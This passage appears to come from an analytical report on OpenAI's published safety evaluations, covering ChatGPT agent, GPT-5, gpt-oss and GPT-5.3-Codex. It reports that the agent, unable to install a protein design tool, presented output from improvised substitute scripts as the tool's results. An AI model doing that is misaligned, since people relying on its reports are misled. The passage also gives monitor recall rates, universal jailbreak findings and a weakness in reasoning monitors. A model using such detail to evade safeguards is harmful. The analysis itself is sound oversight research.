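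After the move, readers could no longer choose a test and compare many models on it in a single table. Each system card compares a new model with a few predecessors that OpenAI has selected. A site made up of system cards also has a gap wherever OpenAI publishes no card. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, had no card of its own, according to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The original hub had filled this kind of gap for GPT-4.1.

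### Why a perfect score can carry little information

When the hub opened, OpenAI's standard disallowed content test was nearly saturated. Most models scored about 0.99, so the test barely distinguished between them. OpenAI had already added a harder "challenge" set, on which GPT-4.1 scored 0.86.

Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that the agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, scored 1.000 in six of the eight standard categories and no lower than 0.988 in the other two. OpenAI wrote that the test "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety and that it planned to stop publishing the results.

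The Production Benchmarks were its replacement. OpenAI built them from longer conversations that are more like real use, and made them deliberately difficult. The agent scored between 0.803, for threatening harassment, and 0.989, for extremism. Three categories have the same name in both sets:

| Category | Agent, standard test | Agent, Production Benchmarks | o3, Production Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
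| Sexual content involving minors | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.779 |
| Non-violent illicit activity | 1.000 | 0.826 | 0.739 |
| Violent illicit activity | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.838 |

In the first of these categories, the agent had no recorded failures on the old test and failed about one conversation in seven on the new one. The model was the same, so the difference comes entirely from the questions. OpenAI judged the agent and o3 to be equal on the old test, but the agent did better than o3 in all eleven categories of the new one.

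OpenAI found much the same with its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that they generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini on the standard test but tended to do significantly better on the Production Benchmarks.

OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty and warned in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card that error rates on them "are not representative of average production traffic". The lower scores therefore do not mean that ChatGPT agent gives an unsafe answer in a seventh of ordinary conversations on a subject. The scores are useful for ranking models and finding weaknesses, but not for estimating how often harm occurs.

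### Changed tests and broken comparisons

OpenAI had good reason to replace a saturated test. But each replacement makes it harder to track safety over time, one of the hub's stated aims.

The scores for o3 show how misleading this can be. In May 2025, o3 and every other model on the hub scored 0.85 or lower on StrongReject. In the ChatGPT agent card two months later, o3 scored between 0.986 and 0.997 on a test with the same name. Most of that apparent improvement probably comes from the scoring. On the hub, OpenAI counted only the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques for each prompt, while in the card it reported the "not_unsafe" rate without mentioning that restriction.

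Similarly, the best SimpleQA accuracy on the hub was 0.59, but o3 scored 0.954 in the July card because OpenAI now let it search the web. OpenAI explained this change clearly in the card. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT agent sometimes lost points because its more thorough research exposed possible flaws in the grading rubric, including places where Wikipedia may be wrong.

By August 2026 OpenAI had changed its jailbreak and hallucination evaluations again. The jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 used attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation, and OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive". The hallucination test used difficult prompts, including conversations that users had flagged for errors, and a grader with web access. Because of these changes, readers can't compare the figures with those from May 2025 to find a trend.

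OpenAI partly makes up for this by retesting older models. In the GPT-5 system card, for instance, it compared the new models with the latest versions of o3 and GPT-4o. Readers can therefore compare results fairly reliably within one table, but usually not between tables. If OpenAI kept running a few old tests alongside the new ones, as it did for disallowed content in the summer of 2025, readers could follow the trend for longer.

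### What the hub leaves out

OpenAI chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* pointed out that this leaves no guarantee the company will share every problem it finds. The seminar presentation in Seoul noted that the contents of the standard and challenge sets were not public, so outsiders could not repeat those tests. Outsiders can only partly check even StrongReject, because OpenAI described in the ChatGPT agent card how it inserted known jailbreaks into its own test prompts and scored the responses with its own policy graders.

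OpenAI acknowledged some of these limits, calling the hub a "snapshot" and a "subset" of its safety tests and advising readers to consult its system cards as well. None of the four families of tests measured flattery, the fault that had led OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update.

OpenAI has since acknowledged a further weakness of fixed tests. In December 2026 the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна summarised an OpenAI article in *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. According to the summary, fixed tests are useful for comparing generations of models and catching regressions, but they cover only known risks, and models can recognise them and adjust their answers. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026), by OpenAI researchers, tested forecasts like those in the GPT-5.6 card, which are based on past conversations. Where the rate of misbehaviour changed by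 at least half after a release, this method predicted the new rate substantially better than the alternatives tested, including tests made of challenging prompts.

The hub's most important omission is scores for the Preparedness Framework's Tracked Categories of severe risk, which OpenAI covers in system cards instead. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on the hub's standard test and still be dangerous enough to need the framework's strongest release safeguards. ChatGPT agent, for example, has a row of 1.000 scores and was the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology.

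## ChatGPT agent treated as High biological capability, July 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The product combined deep research with Operator, an earlier tool that could click and type in a web browser, and added a restricted terminal for running code. In the system card published that day, OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, so it needed sufficient safeguards before release. OpenAI had argued that earlier models were not capable enough to be dangerous, but it now had to argue that safeguards made a model that might be dangerous safe.

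### Why OpenAI acted without "definitive evidence"

OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the test for High. It applied the High rules anyway because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold and the agent was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that several recent gains, each of which might look minor, could together put a model over the threshold.

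This deals with a weakness in testing models one at a time. A company that compares each model only with the one before it could cross a threshold in small steps without noticing.

The same reasoning casts doubt on OpenAI's earlier ratings. If the agent was only slightly better than o3 and might have reached High, then o3, which OpenAI had rated below High a month earlier, might have reached it too. Stein-Perlman wrote in August 2025 that AI companies' test reports had not supported their claims that earlier models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. By June, however, OpenAI had added early versions of its biological safeguards to o3 and other models, so o3 had some protection despite its lower rating.

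OpenAI had announced the change in advance. On 18 June 2025, its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) predicted that upcoming models would reach High. Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected this of "some of the successors of our o3", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). In the June post, OpenAI also promised not to release a High model until it was confident that it had sufficiently mitigated the risks, even if that meant delaying the release, limiting who could use the model or turning off features. OpenAI first had to act on this promise a month later.

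Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision as a response to uncertainty (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). He could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. He argued that materials are less of a barrier to making biological weapons than nuclear ones, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills, and an AI model can make the knowledge less scarce.

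### What the capability tests found

The test results were mixed. For most of the biology tests, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of the agent, without refusal training.

| Test | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Five stages of creating a biological threat | Above 20% in every stage, as was o3 with web browsing |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions about laboratory problems | No higher than earlier models, though every model, even GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40% |
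| Protocol errors | Mistakes in 108 laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in writing | Above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but not above the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| World-Class Biology | Ten questions that need a thorough literature search | 4 right, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

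The World-Class Biology result, the clearest sign of progress, came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually gets wrong, so the scores exaggerate the overall difference between the two models. The sample was also small, at ten questions. If the agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance of getting each question right in a single attempt, it would have got four or more right about 5% of the time. The result is decent evidence that the agent was better at research that depends on searching, but it gives only a rough idea of how much better.

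SecureBio found that the agent performed at about o3's level on tasks where searching mattered less. It failed on 15 hard questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, as o3 generally had. It scored below o3 on two other SecureBio tests, but those scores are hard to interpret because the agent apparently changed during the testing and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of running a long series of searches.

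SecureBio also gave the agent practical tasks on a computer. The agent designed DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique almost perfectly in nearly every run, and partly succeeded at a simulated attempt to get a pathogen by evading an established control. In another task, it could not install a protein design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. Two virologists then questioned the agent for about ten hours. They found it was better than earlier models at locating obscure publications and could handle background research, experimental design and practical advice in a single interaction. SecureBio judged that the agent's ability to retrieve and analyse many sources would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

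OpenAI also invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to use the helpful-only version for three to five hours each. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to a subject expert on knowledge questions but was less reliable on tasks that required it to operate tools. The experts expected it to most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience. Some of its errors could have wasted months of a semi-experienced user's work and thousands of dollars. The experts thought that an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the real threat was a resourceful novice who persisted.

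As with o1, none of these tests measured how much the unprotected model helps novices, and the seven experts could only estimate it. In June, OpenAI had said it was investing in laboratory studies of how novices perform on harmless substitute tasks. Such studies would provide more direct evidence, but the agent's system card includes no results from one. OpenAI was right not to claim certainty, because its tests could not provide it.

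### The safeguards, from threat model to security

OpenAI first worked with biosecurity experts to identify how someone might use the agent to cause severe harm. The resulting threat model has two main routes. In the first, a novice obtains or creates a known biological threat, which is the danger the High threshold describes. In the second, an expert uses the model to create, modify or deploy a known threat. The biosecurity experts raised this route, and OpenAI added protections against it before launch.

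They then broke down how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. A step counted as critical if the attacker could not do without it, several kinds of attacker would need it, and AI could play a central part in completing it. OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to keep using the model for weeks or months. Much of the case for the other safeguards depends on this conclusion, because such prolonged use would give OpenAI time to notice and ban the attacker.

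As the next layer, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and never to give detailed, usable instructions on dual-use topics, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. In tests using prompts from red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, the agent responded safely to 87.9% of prompts, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, which OpenAI did not consider High. On a second set of risky prompts, chosen to resemble real use, the agent scored 96.9% and o4-mini 90.5%.

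Two automated monitors check what gets past the training. The first is a fast topic classifier that flags content about biology. It caught 96% of such content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic. Anything it flags goes to a reasoning monitor, a slower model that decides whether the content is too dangerous to show. OpenAI tested the second monitor on deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, and it caught 83.8% of the dangerous ones. According to OpenAI, the monitors cover all of the agent's traffic and check users' messages, calls to external tools and the final answer.

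OpenAI set the monitors to catch as much as possible and accepted more false alarms as a result. About 35% of what the reasoning monitor flagged in its test was acceptable content. OpenAI also reports "system reliability" above 99.9% for both monitors, without defining the term. It presumably refers to how often the monitors run when they should, which is different from the share of dangerous content they catch.

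Account enforcement is meant to deal with persistent misuse. Automated systems and human reviewers look for users seeking biological weapons, and OpenAI can ban them or, in extreme cases, report them to the police. OpenAI tested this process on two days of red-teaming traffic. Every active red teamer entered the high-risk queue, and staff banned their accounts. This shows that the process can catch people who attack the system intensively. OpenAI also described measures against people who use several accounts, but reported no test of them.

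OpenAI also opened a bug bounty, a programme that invites outsiders to report weaknesses. Researchers could take part by invitation or application, and had to use a single universal jailbreak to get through a series of questions. A response team was to reproduce each reported jailbreak and fix the gap. The Preparedness Framework lists the time taken to patch a jailbreak as one possible measure of how well safeguards work, but OpenAI published no patching time for the agent.

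The last layer is security against theft. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without OpenAI's monitors and might be able to remove its refusal training. OpenAI's short section on security lists access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on data leaving its systems, monitoring and dedicated security teams. It gives no test results, and most of it closely follows a paragraph OpenAI published in June, when the company said its current models were below High.

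### How the published rates combine

To see how layers of imperfect safeguards can work together, suppose that people send 1,000 dangerous prompts like those from the biologists, and that the three published rates apply to all of them independently.

- Refusal training produces a safe response to 879 prompts and leaves 121 unsafe responses.
- The topic classifier passes 96% of those, or about 116, to the reasoning monitor and misses about 5.
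- The reasoning monitor catches 83.8% of the 116, or about 97, and misses about 19.

An unsafe response reaches the user on about 2.4% of prompts, or one in 42 (0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024). With the more realistic prompts, on which the model was safe 96.9% of the time, the rate is about 0.6%, or one in 165.

OpenAI measured the two rates on different sets of examples, and neither is a real-world failure rate. It tested the topic classifier on machine-labeled examples that resembled ordinary traffic. It tested the reasoning monitor on examples chosen partly because an earlier version had missed them, so the monitor's recall on typical dangerous requests is probably higher than 0.838.

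The calculation also assumes that failures in different layers are independent, which is unlikely. A prompt that disguises a dangerous request as routine research may get past both the model and the monitors for the same reason. All 121 unsafe responses would reach the user if the monitors missed every one of them, and none would if the monitors missed only content that the model had already handled safely. Even if all the rates came from the same prompts, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 12.1%.

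An average also hides the risk from universal jailbreaks. An attacker who finds one can reuse it, and may succeed close to 100% of the time until OpenAI fixes the flaw. But one unsafe answer is far from a weapon, and each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to detect the attacker. OpenAI therefore made preventing universal jailbreaks the core of its work and did not rely on these rates to make its case.

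In June, Heidecke said that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000 performance" would be enough and that OpenAI needed "near perfection", as quoted in Dataconomy's *OpenAI fears its next AI could help build bioweapons* (2025). It is unclear whether he meant each layer, the complete system or the tests themselves. No single layer came close in the published results, and OpenAI did not publish a rate for the complete system, so nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI met his standard.

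### Red teaming by biologists and FAR.AI

OpenAI also tested the layers together. It asked 16 experienced red teamers, all with biosafety-relevant PhDs, to attack a pre-release version of the product that included early versions of the monitors. They tried to obtain specific information relevant to OpenAI's threat model and submitted conversations they considered unsafe.

They made 179 submissions and judged the conversations in 110 of them unsafe. They thought the other 69 were safe but worth a closer look, including 25 in which the agent had refused harmless requests. Of the 179, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says that before launch it either fixed the problem behind each of the 16 or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

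Red teamers submitted only the conversations they found noteworthy, and a submission could include several, so 16 out of 179 is not a 9% failure rate. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds, or say how many of the 16 it fixed and how many it reclassified as acceptable. Fixing 16 dangerous failures would be much stronger evidence of the testing's value than fixing two and reclassifying 14.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, spent 40 hours over two weeks trying to break the safeguards. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some layers but not all. It also identified a structural weakness in the system, which relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the whole defence. FAR.AI still considered this monitoring more robust than checking only the final answer, because it can account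 for the model's intent. It concluded that the agent appeared more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

FAR.AI tested for forty hours, while OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who might spend weeks or months. The UK AI Security Institute, which had more time and access, found seven universal attacks, all of which OpenAI says it patched. FAR.AI's failure to find a complete break is therefore better evidence that breaking the system took effort than that it was impossible. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company's other stress tests of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns, but most readers can judge only the results OpenAI chose to describe.

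### The novice study

For OpenAI's remaining test, a contractor recruited people with backgrounds in science and technology but no biological training. After at least a day of practice with ChatGPT agent, each participant took two 60-minute quizzes, one on producing abrin, a plant toxin, and the other on producing the bacterium that causes anthrax. They could use search engines and other resources for one quiz, and had ChatGPT agent for the other.

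| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) |

Participants with the agent scored 5.8 points higher on abrin and 0.9 points lower on anthrax. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not greatly affect their ability to answer the questions.

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect of 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly 14 to 16 points on these quizzes. A study of this size can easily miss a smaller effect. OpenAI's published margins of error imply that the true difference on the abrin quiz could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15, so the study cannot exclude a moderate benefit there. For anthrax, the range runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 11.

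OpenAI tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and found no significant evidence that it was (p = 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax). A non-significant result does not by itself show that the effect is small. Testing instead for an effect below 0.6 gives p-values of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax, so the evidence against a large effect is fairly strong for anthrax but only borderline for abrin.

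The study also does not show how much the model would help a novice without safeguards, because participants used the product interface and OpenAI presented the exercise as a test of its safeguards. An hour-long written quiz is very different from the weeks or months of persistent use that OpenAI expects from an attacker, and a good written answer does not show that someone would succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI had based its detailed threat model on a virus, but neither quiz covered one.

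OpenAI was suitably cautious in describing the novice study, calling it "not a perfect proxy for real world conditions". It was less careful later in the card, where it considered whether users could assemble dangerous knowledge from many small, harmless-looking answers and rated that risk low, "as demonstrated by" the study. A single session with two quizzes cannot demonstrate that the risk is low, especially when the study could have missed a moderate effect.

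### NTI's praise and AI Lab Watch's criticism

Soon after the launch, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, published Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as High before it had definitive evidence, publishing a detailed card and using outside red teamers. She recommended the approach as a model for other developers.

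Teran based her assessment on OpenAI's account of its safeguards and reported no tests of her own. She left the most important questions open, including how well the system would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for a planned programme with fewer restrictions, and how quickly it would detect a malicious user. She wrote that "the real test" would be how the protections performed in practice. Her article supports OpenAI's decision to be cautious much more strongly than it supports the claim that the safeguards were sufficient.

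Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, had criticised the standard itself three months before the launch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the requirements for High "super vague". Stein-Perlman argued that telling a company to sufficiently minimise a risk would be equally appropriate at any level of danger, so it does not explain what High requires in particular. Stein-Perlman also found it impossible to evaluate OpenAI's level of security from the framework's principles, and thought their general direction was fine but that they contained too little to hold OpenAI to account.

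The agent's card supports this criticism of the security controls. For High models, OpenAI had committed to practices such as strict access limits, multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and regular third-party audits, with public summaries of the findings. In the card, OpenAI did not mention an audit or explicitly state that it met the High security standard. It wrote that it was activating the "associated safeguards", which should include security, but readers have to infer this.

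NTI mainly assessed whether OpenAI was right to act early and explain what it had done, while AI Lab Watch assessed whether the rules were precise enough to test, so the two disagree less than they appear to. OpenAI could deserve NTI's praise for its decision and still have written a standard too imprecise for outsiders to show when it falls short.

Outsiders examined some parts of the system directly. SecureBio tested the model's abilities, and FAR.AI and government testers attacked the safeguards. OpenAI published these findings in its own system card, so it controlled the wording. SecureBio has since released its own reports on some pre-release assessments, including one of GPT-5.5, so readers can compare the two accounts.

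No outsider could confirm several other claims from what OpenAI published:

- that the monitors covered all of the agent's traffic
- that their recall was as high as reported, since the test examples were private
- that OpenAI had properly fixed or reclassified the 16 submissions above its thresholds
- that its measures against banned users with new accounts worked
- that its security controls could prevent the theft of the model.

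OpenAI had good reason to withhold some details, since a list of the prompts that defeated its monitors would help attackers. That reason applies less to an auditor's name, a summary of an audit or the typical time it takes to fix a jailbreak.

### Did the framework require this step?

The framework did not clearly require OpenAI to treat the agent as High. The Safety Advisory Group is not bound by the automated test scores, and OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI did not publish the score thresholds that would have indicated High, so readers cannot tell whether the agent reached them. But the results were mixed enough that the group could probably have defended a rating below High, as OpenAI had done for o3.

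If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards before it makes a formal decision. OpenAI's June forecast suggests that this duty already applied. But without a High rating, OpenAI would not have had to finish the work before release. By treating the agent as High, it made sufficient safeguards a condition of the launch.

OpenAI went modestly beyond what its framework required when it treated ChatGPT agent as High, because the wording left room for a less demanding choice. It also went somewhat further in protecting against misuse by experts, since the definition of High covers only help for novices. It could reasonably be argued that OpenAI merely applied its own rule correctly, and that the word "precautionary" makes an ordinary judgement sound generous. The framework does not require definitive evidence, and OpenAI regards its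 test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, so on this reading a model at the edge of the threshold that keeps improving should count as High.

OpenAI's record on the duties that followed is uneven. It kept its promises to describe its safeguards against misuse and to put them in place before release, and outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked, though imperfectly. Whether it met the High security standard remains unproven. The framework also lists a report on safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model itself pursues harmful aims, as a potential response when a model is High in any category. OpenAI included no such report in the system card and did not assess the product's ability to act alone over long periods, even though it was an agent. The framework does not make clear whether the report was mandatory at that point.

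OpenAI had worked on biological and chemical safeguards for more than a year, and the precaution meant that some scientists with legitimate questions would receive vague answers or none. But nothing in the public record shows that the precaution delayed the launch, which came while Google and Anthropic were launching agents of their own. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI would accept extra work and some frustrated users for the sake of caution, but it does not show that OpenAI would hold back a finished product.

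## The same rule applied to GPT-5, gpt-oss and GPT-5.3-Codex

Within seven months of releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had to apply its rules for High models in three harder cases. It sold GPT-5 to outside developers, whose users it could not see directly. It gave away the weights of gpt-oss, so it could not monitor or recall the model. When it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, a rule applied to use of the model by its own staff as well as by customers.

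### GPT-5 and the move to the API

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after the agent. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI again treated a model as High in biology without definitive evidence.

The case for treating gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, as High was, if anything, weaker than before. SecureBio found it about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. OpenAI said its main reason was to prepare for future updates that might be more capable. It restricted its main product before the tests clearly required it, which is good evidence that the July decision was not a one-off.

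OpenAI carried over most of the agent's safeguards to GPT-5, including the threat model, the two-stage monitoring, the account bans and the process for fixing jailbreaks. It used the same monitors and reprinted the agent's test results for them, but it retested the refusal training on the same two sets of prompts. GPT-5 responded safely to 92.1% of the red teamers' prompts, compared with 87.9% for the agent, and to 95.7% of the more realistic ones, compared with 96.9%. OpenAI relied on its novice study again, although the participants had used ChatGPT agent rather than GPT-5.

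The main change was that OpenAI, for the first time, offered a model it treated as High in biology through its API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. A developer's app may have thousands of users, and OpenAI may see all their requests as coming from one customer. OpenAI therefore added a field called "safety_identifier", which developers can use to label each user so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole app.

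The field is optional at first. OpenAI said it would recommend the field to developers after repeated harmful requests and might revoke access for those who refused to use it. It could also hold back answers to flagged users until its monitors had checked them, or ask developers for identity or payment details. OpenAI has agreed not to store the model's output for some business customers, though it still screens that output for biological dangers. This probably makes it harder to spot someone who misuses the model slowly over weeks or months, the pattern OpenAI considers most likely.

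Outside testers found weaknesses, but few that got through every layer:

- Nineteen red teamers with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours on the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of the reports contained information of practical use for bioweapons, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.
- People using a platform run by Gray Swan, a security company, succeeded in 277 of 28,367 attempts, or about 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. It attributed the other two to errors in its grading.
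- FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the API and found one possible way past the monitoring, but it made the model's answers substantially worse.
- The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that evaded every layer.

OpenAI wrote that the institute's jailbreak "is being patched", so it apparently launched GPT-5 before finishing the fix. It had reported the institute's attacks on ChatGPT agent as already fixed. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such a jailbreak would have set off numerous flags and eventually been banned. That is plausible, but it makes the safety case depend more on catching attackers and less on blocking their attacks.

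### gpt-oss: attacking the model before giving it away

OpenAI had released the two gpt-oss models earlier the same month. Most of OpenAI's biology safeguards do not work once outsiders have a model's weights, so a High rating would have made it very hard to release gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore had much more to lose from a cautious rating of gpt-oss than from one of GPT-5.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, OpenAI fine-tuned it to simulate an attack, as version 2 of its framework suggests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to make the model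 as dangerous as they could.

OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. For biology, they trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions. In early tests it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

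Fine-tuning substantially improved many of the biology scores. But the model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four main biology tests, by one point, and still did worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model.

Cybersecurity training made little difference. Without hints, the original model, the fine-tuned version and o3 all failed to complete any of the simulated network attacks. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and stopping too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them.

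OpenAI concluded that even a determined attacker could not bring gpt-oss up to High. The conclusion is convincing for cybersecurity, where the model was far below the level of a capable attacker. In biology, the argument relies on the comparison with o3, which was close to the threshold. GPT-5 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss both performed at about o3's level in SecureBio's results, yet in the same month OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High and gpt-oss as below it.

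OpenAI can reasonably defend this difference, because it expected to make GPT-5 more capable through updates, while its tests of gpt-oss already included the improvements an attacker might make. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated the worst case, since they used small training sets and simple tools and did not try further pre-training on biological data. Outsiders can also keep improving a downloaded model for years. If uncertainty was a reason for caution with GPT-5, it was a stronger reason with gpt-oss, because OpenAI could not take that model back after releasing it.

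OpenAI also judged that gpt-oss would add little to the risk from other open models. The researchers compared gpt-oss with rival models that they had not fine-tuned, which probably made it look relatively more dangerous than it was. They warned that a series of releases could push open models towards High even if each added only a little.

### What the outside reviewers changed

Few organisations outside the large AI companies can run fine-tuning experiments on this scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this as the reason the company asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the tests.

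One of the reviewers was METR. It read an early draft, the details of the training data and records of tests on a fine-tuned o4-mini, then made 17 recommendations. METR (2025) later published its own account of how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to show more of its abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Reducing risk | 1 | 0 |
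| Providing other information | 3 | 1 |

That makes eight, while OpenAI counted nine. The difference may come from one recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed.

OpenAI implemented five of the six recommendations that METR classed as urgent. It corrected a version of the protocol test that had overstated models' abilities, and reran all the models. It also added the training data on faulty protocols, defined the attacker more clearly, published refusal data and showed how results on one test changed with more computing time.

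The sixth was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. METR pressed for this because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so the protocol test seemed especially important to the decision. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders could therefore check much of the experiment, but not the thresholds the model had supposedly failed to reach.

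OpenAI also declined four of the six tests METR suggested. It gave reasons, and some tests may have been impractical, although METR had been told to suggest only work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days. METR was not asked whether OpenAI should release the model, and OpenAI had the right to approve what METR published. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to the confidential draft but said its conclusions had not changed.

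This is one of the better-documented promises OpenAI kept. OpenAI carried out a demanding test before an irreversible release, published the method and changed the work after outside criticism. It later applied the results to gpt-oss-safeguard, a version trained to classify content, without repeating the study. OpenAI justified this by noting that it had trained the new models without additional biological or cybersecurity data.

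### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High rating in cybersecurity

In November 2025, OpenAI predicted in the system card for its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that its models would soon reach High in cybersecurity. It first treated a model as High in that category on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that can work on long tasks by itself.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the High rating as another precaution. The model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, which cover hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks on simulated networks. It completed 12 of 15 network scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI regarded passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The model could not solve any challenge in a test of multi-stage attacks by Irregular, an AI security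 company. OpenAI could therefore have argued for a lower rating, as it could have for ChatGPT agent.

The safeguards resembled those for biology, but OpenAI left more of the model's abilities available because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. Any logged-in user could use its advanced cyber abilities by default. People who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and OpenAI could send some risky requests to a less capable model.

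The monitor was unreliable. On difficult examples, it caught 77.8% of the dangerous user prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous answers. About three-quarters of the answers it flagged were acceptable.

Red teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks to defeat this monitor and found six, along with 14 partial ones. OpenAI decided that these were "not blocking" and that it would fix them later. The red teamers averaged about 229 hours per complete jailbreak, but skill varied widely. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours, although that jailbreak needed repeated attempts to work.

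OpenAI had made preventing universal jailbreaks the core of its work for ChatGPT agent, but it released GPT-5.3-Codex with several known universal jailbreaks and relied more on detecting and banning attackers. This has some logic, since OpenAI expected severe harm to come from long campaigns rather than single answers. Still, OpenAI applied the same rule to both models and accepted much weaker protection for GPT-5.3-Codex.

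OpenAI's account of its security controls also gives little reassurance. The GPT-5.3-Codex card refers to preventing the theft of "model weights used to power ChatGPT agent", evidently because OpenAI reused an old paragraph without changing the product's name.

### The missing safeguards against misalignment

A High rating in cybersecurity, unlike one in biology, also requires safeguards for OpenAI's own use of the model, because a misaligned model could use hacking skills to escape the company's controls or sabotage its research.

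Days after the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of ignoring this requirement (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the case under "Evading the rules".

Three passages in version 2 of OpenAI's framework matter to the dispute:

- The list of what High in cybersecurity requires includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment".
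- The neighbouring description of the risks warns that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to bypass OpenAI's controls could compromise its ability to manage every other risk.
- In a separate table, the potential response to long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories".

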